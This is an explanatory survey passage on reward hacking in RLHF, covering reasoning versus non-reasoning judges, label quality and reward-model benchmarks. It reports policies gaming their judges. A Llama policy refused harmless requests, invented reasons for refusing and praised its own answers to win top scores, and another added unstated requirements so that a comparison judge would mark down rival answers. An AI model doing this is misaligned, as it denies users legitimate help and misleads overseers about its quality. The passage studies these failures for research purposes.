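Liu and colleagues compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason first. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 answers labeled by the gold judge.

The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of

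1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the gold score. A judge that is off by 3 points gets 0.89, and one that gives an invalid score gets −1. This stage mostly reduced formatting failures, from 5–10% of outputs to under 1%, so the reasoning judges had learned most of their grading skill by imitation.

The researchers then used each judge to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Qwen3 with 4 billion. They scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge.

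#### Larger judges without reasoning

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely hacking its reward. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and declined later, but policies still hacked the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was 1.75 to 3.5 times their size. None of the KL penalties tried with this judge, with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, prevented the hacking.

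#### Separating reasoning from better training data

The gold scores of policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, with no collapse. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but still declined afterwards.

These reasoning judges also received much more information from the gold judge, because each training example contained a written explanation as well as a score. Liu and colleagues therefore trained other reasoning judges using only reinforcement learning on the gold scores. They also gave a non-reasoning judge grading criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt.

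| Judge | What it received from the gold judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores and grading criteria | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Severe hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores and written reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
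| 8B, reasoning | Scores and written reasoning | 89.3 | High gold scores |

(Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.)

Policies also hacked the reasoning judges trained only on scores, so reasoning before scoring wasn't enough by itself. The judges had to learn to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. This may help explain why Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, which never saw their gold judge's reasoning, usually trained worse policies than answer-only judges did.

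The amount of reasoning mattered as well. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate the gold judge at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which produced an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. Policies hacked the low-effort judge most severely. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but their gold scores were lower than those of policies trained with the high-effort judge. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the judges also imitated different explanations, and the longer ones contained more information about how the gold judge grades.

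Reasoning judges can need at least as much computation as the policy, because they must write out their reasoning for every answer the policy samples. The researchers used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

#### High scores for bad answers

When Liu and colleagues read the answers with the highest gold scores, they found that the Llama policy had learned to write for the judge instead of the user. In more than 100 examples they checked, it consistently refused harmless requests, invented reasons for refusing and praised its own response. The gold judge gave the top score to a refusal to write a short essay about personal habits.

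The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about answers designed to win a high score. The researchers revised them several times to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for harder questions, including programming and mathematics. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3 model, but only 39.1% on the harder questions.

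Another Llama policy did better on the harder questions after training with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its answers added requirements that the user never stated but that the answers already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request and mark down the other model's answer for missing them.

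A policy therefore doesn't have to be better at the task than a judge to fool it. An 8-billion-parameter model fooled two much more capable models after enough training against a small judge. The two Qwen policies trained by the same kind of judge did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. With only one policy from each model family, we can't tell whether size or ability contributed to those differences.

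### When a policy fools the gold judge

The proxy–gold gap leaves out the gold judge's own errors. A reward model that imitates the gold judge more closely reduces the gap, but if it also learns the gold judge's weaknesses, training against it can make the policy's answers worse. An invented example on the same 0–9 scale shows how misleading the measured gap can become:

| Training judge | Proxy score | Gold score | True quality | Measured gap | Real gap |
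|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor imitation of the gold judge | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Close imitation of the gold judge | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The measured gap shrinks from 7 to 1, even though the policy's answers have become worse. A developer who saw only the proxy and gold scores would think the better judge had nearly solved the problem.

This possibility weakens every comparison that relies on a learned gold judge, especially those that test whether stronger reward models help, because a stronger reward model often resembles the gold judge more closely. Gao and colleagues' larger proxies probably did.

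The failures of the non-reasoning judges aren't in doubt, because their policies' gold scores fell. Experiments that check answers exactly also avoid the problem, such as the mathematics experiments by Wang and by Kenton's team, and the AIME results in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

Adding another language model as a second gold judge may not be enough. GPT-4.1 used a different grading format and prompts from gpt-oss-120b but overrated the same kind of answer. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share more weaknesses than two models from different companies would. Newer and more capable judges might detect these answers, but a policy trained against close imitations of those judges could find different weaknesses. In this case, reading a sample of the answers revealed a problem that both judges missed.

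### Better labels

Imitating written reasoning is one way to get more information from a stronger judge. A developer could also keep the reward model's size fixed and replace labels from a weak source with more accurate ones. Le and colleagues measured how much better labels would help when the reward model is given new kinds of comparisons.

They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a weak model on half of the training data with the original labels. The weak model then labeled the other half, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on original labels. They tested every reward model on its own dataset and on the other two in its category, without further training.

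The results for Llama reward models on two of the helpfulness datasets show the problem:

| Training data | Labels | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Weak model's | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | Original | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Original | 67.8% | 72.6% |

The reward model in the first row beat its weak teacher on HelpSteer3, where the teacher's accuracy was 74.0%. On Anthropic Helpful, it did little better than guessing, and its accuracy was 18.2 points below that of a reward model trained on that dataset. Training on the original HelpSteer3 labels would recover 6.6 of those points, but the other 11.7 come from training on a different dataset.

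Across tests on unfamiliar datasets, the average shortfall was 6.37 points. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 of those points, so better labels would have removed less than a fifth of the shortfall. The change of dataset accounted for the other 5.22. When Le and colleagues tested reward models on the same dataset the models were trained on, weak labels accounted for a shortfall of only about one point on average.

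Some of the shortfall may not be error, because a reward model could learn one group's preferences correctly and still disagree with another group's. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the datasets used different labeling rules. The study changed the prompts, answers and labeling rules together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

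Le and colleagues also developed ANCHOR, a training method that discourages large changes to the reward model's internal representations. It adds a penalty based on the squared distance between the model's representation of a response and the original pretrained model's. ANCHOR reduced the part of the shortfall due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it couldn't remove the larger part due to the change of dataset. In one case, an ANCHOR-trained Qwen reward model was still less accurate on an unfamiliar dataset than its weak teacher (56.8% compared with 59.4%).

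The study didn't train any policies. It tested optimization only by choosing the best of four existing answers, which corresponds to at most 0.64 nats of KL. ANCHOR improved these choices by an average of 2.2 percentage points over ordinary training on weak labels, but reinforcement learning would optimize much more strongly against the reward model's errors.

A strong policy may create a similar shift if its answers differ from those the reward model learned from. In that case, retraining the reward model on the policy's own answers might help more than relabeling the old answers more accurately.

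### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually look at benchmark accuracy when choosing between reward models, but it can be a very poor guide to the results of training. In Liu and colleagues' table, the judge with the highest agreement with the gold judge, at 89.7, led to severe hacking, while one with an agreement of 85.9 produced high gold scores. Those high scores were largely undeserved, but agreement with the gold judge didn't predict even the gold scores.

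The NVIDIA team similarly found that reward models with low scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, usually produced poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't necessarily produce the best policy. Their four sizes of reward model scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2, which gives little indication that the smallest would reward length so strongly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reports that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much overoptimization they allow.

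One reason is that a benchmark tests whether a reward model can distinguish a few given answers, while optimization searches many answers for the highest score. Suppose one reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 95% of the time, and another does so 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that a correct answer outscores nine wrong ones is 0.95⁹, or 63%, for the first model and 0.99⁹, or 91%, for the second. The difference between the models grows from 4 points on single pairs to 28 points with nine wrong answers, and training can produce thousands of wrong answers.

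The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and see how good the policy becomes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call this the gold-standard approach but consider it prohibitively expensive, so they looked for cheaper measures that predict how people will rate the trained policies.

#### Measuring overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested which kinds of benchmark best predict overoptimization. They measured it with best-of-n on 500 mathematics problems, using up to 1,024 answers per problem. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results and defined the degree of overoptimization as

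γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd.

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the fitted curve for the gold standard and g is the curve for the tested reward model. If the area between the curves is 0.5 and the area under the gold curve is 2, γ is 0.25. A value of zero means the reward model matches the gold standard throughout. In one version of γ, the gold standard was whether the final answer was correct, so this standard didn't depend on a learned judge.

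Computing γ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model calls, too many for routine use. Kim and colleagues therefore compared it with 16 cheaper tests across 14 public reward models. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that each test explains, for one of their two policies:

| Test | r² |
|---|---|
| One human-written correct answer against one wrong answer from an early version of GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 |
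| Three styles of one correct answer against three styles of one wrong answer | 0.41 |
| One machine-written correct answer against one wrong answer from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three correct against three wrong answers from various models, averaged over pairs | 0.89 |
| The same correct answer as in the third row against nine wrong answers from various models, which it must beat | 0.94 |

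The RewardBench-style test predicted almost nothing. The human-written solutions averaged about 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could often pick the right answer from its style without checking the mathematics. Comparing answers of similar length and style removes this shortcut, and using several answers from different models tests more of the errors a policy might exploit. Slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* similarly recommend that developers with a fixed budget add answers per prompt before adding prompts.

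The best test also depends on how the developer will optimize the policy. A test that requires a correct answer to beat every wrong one predicted best-of-n results well, but was less useful for PPO, which learns from differences among many answers instead of just keeping the winner. One test had an r² of almost 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for performance after PPO, for which another test reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as another case of Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark only to predict γ.

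With 16 tests and only 14 reward models, the exact ranking of the best tests could be partly due to chance, though the broad pattern was the same for both policies. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. The new kind of test also did better in a smaller check on programming, but the results on safety were less clear.

Kim and colleagues lacked the resources to test larger reward models or policies, and their tests used answers from a fixed set of models. A reward model could pass these tests and still score a stronger policy's mistakes too highly.
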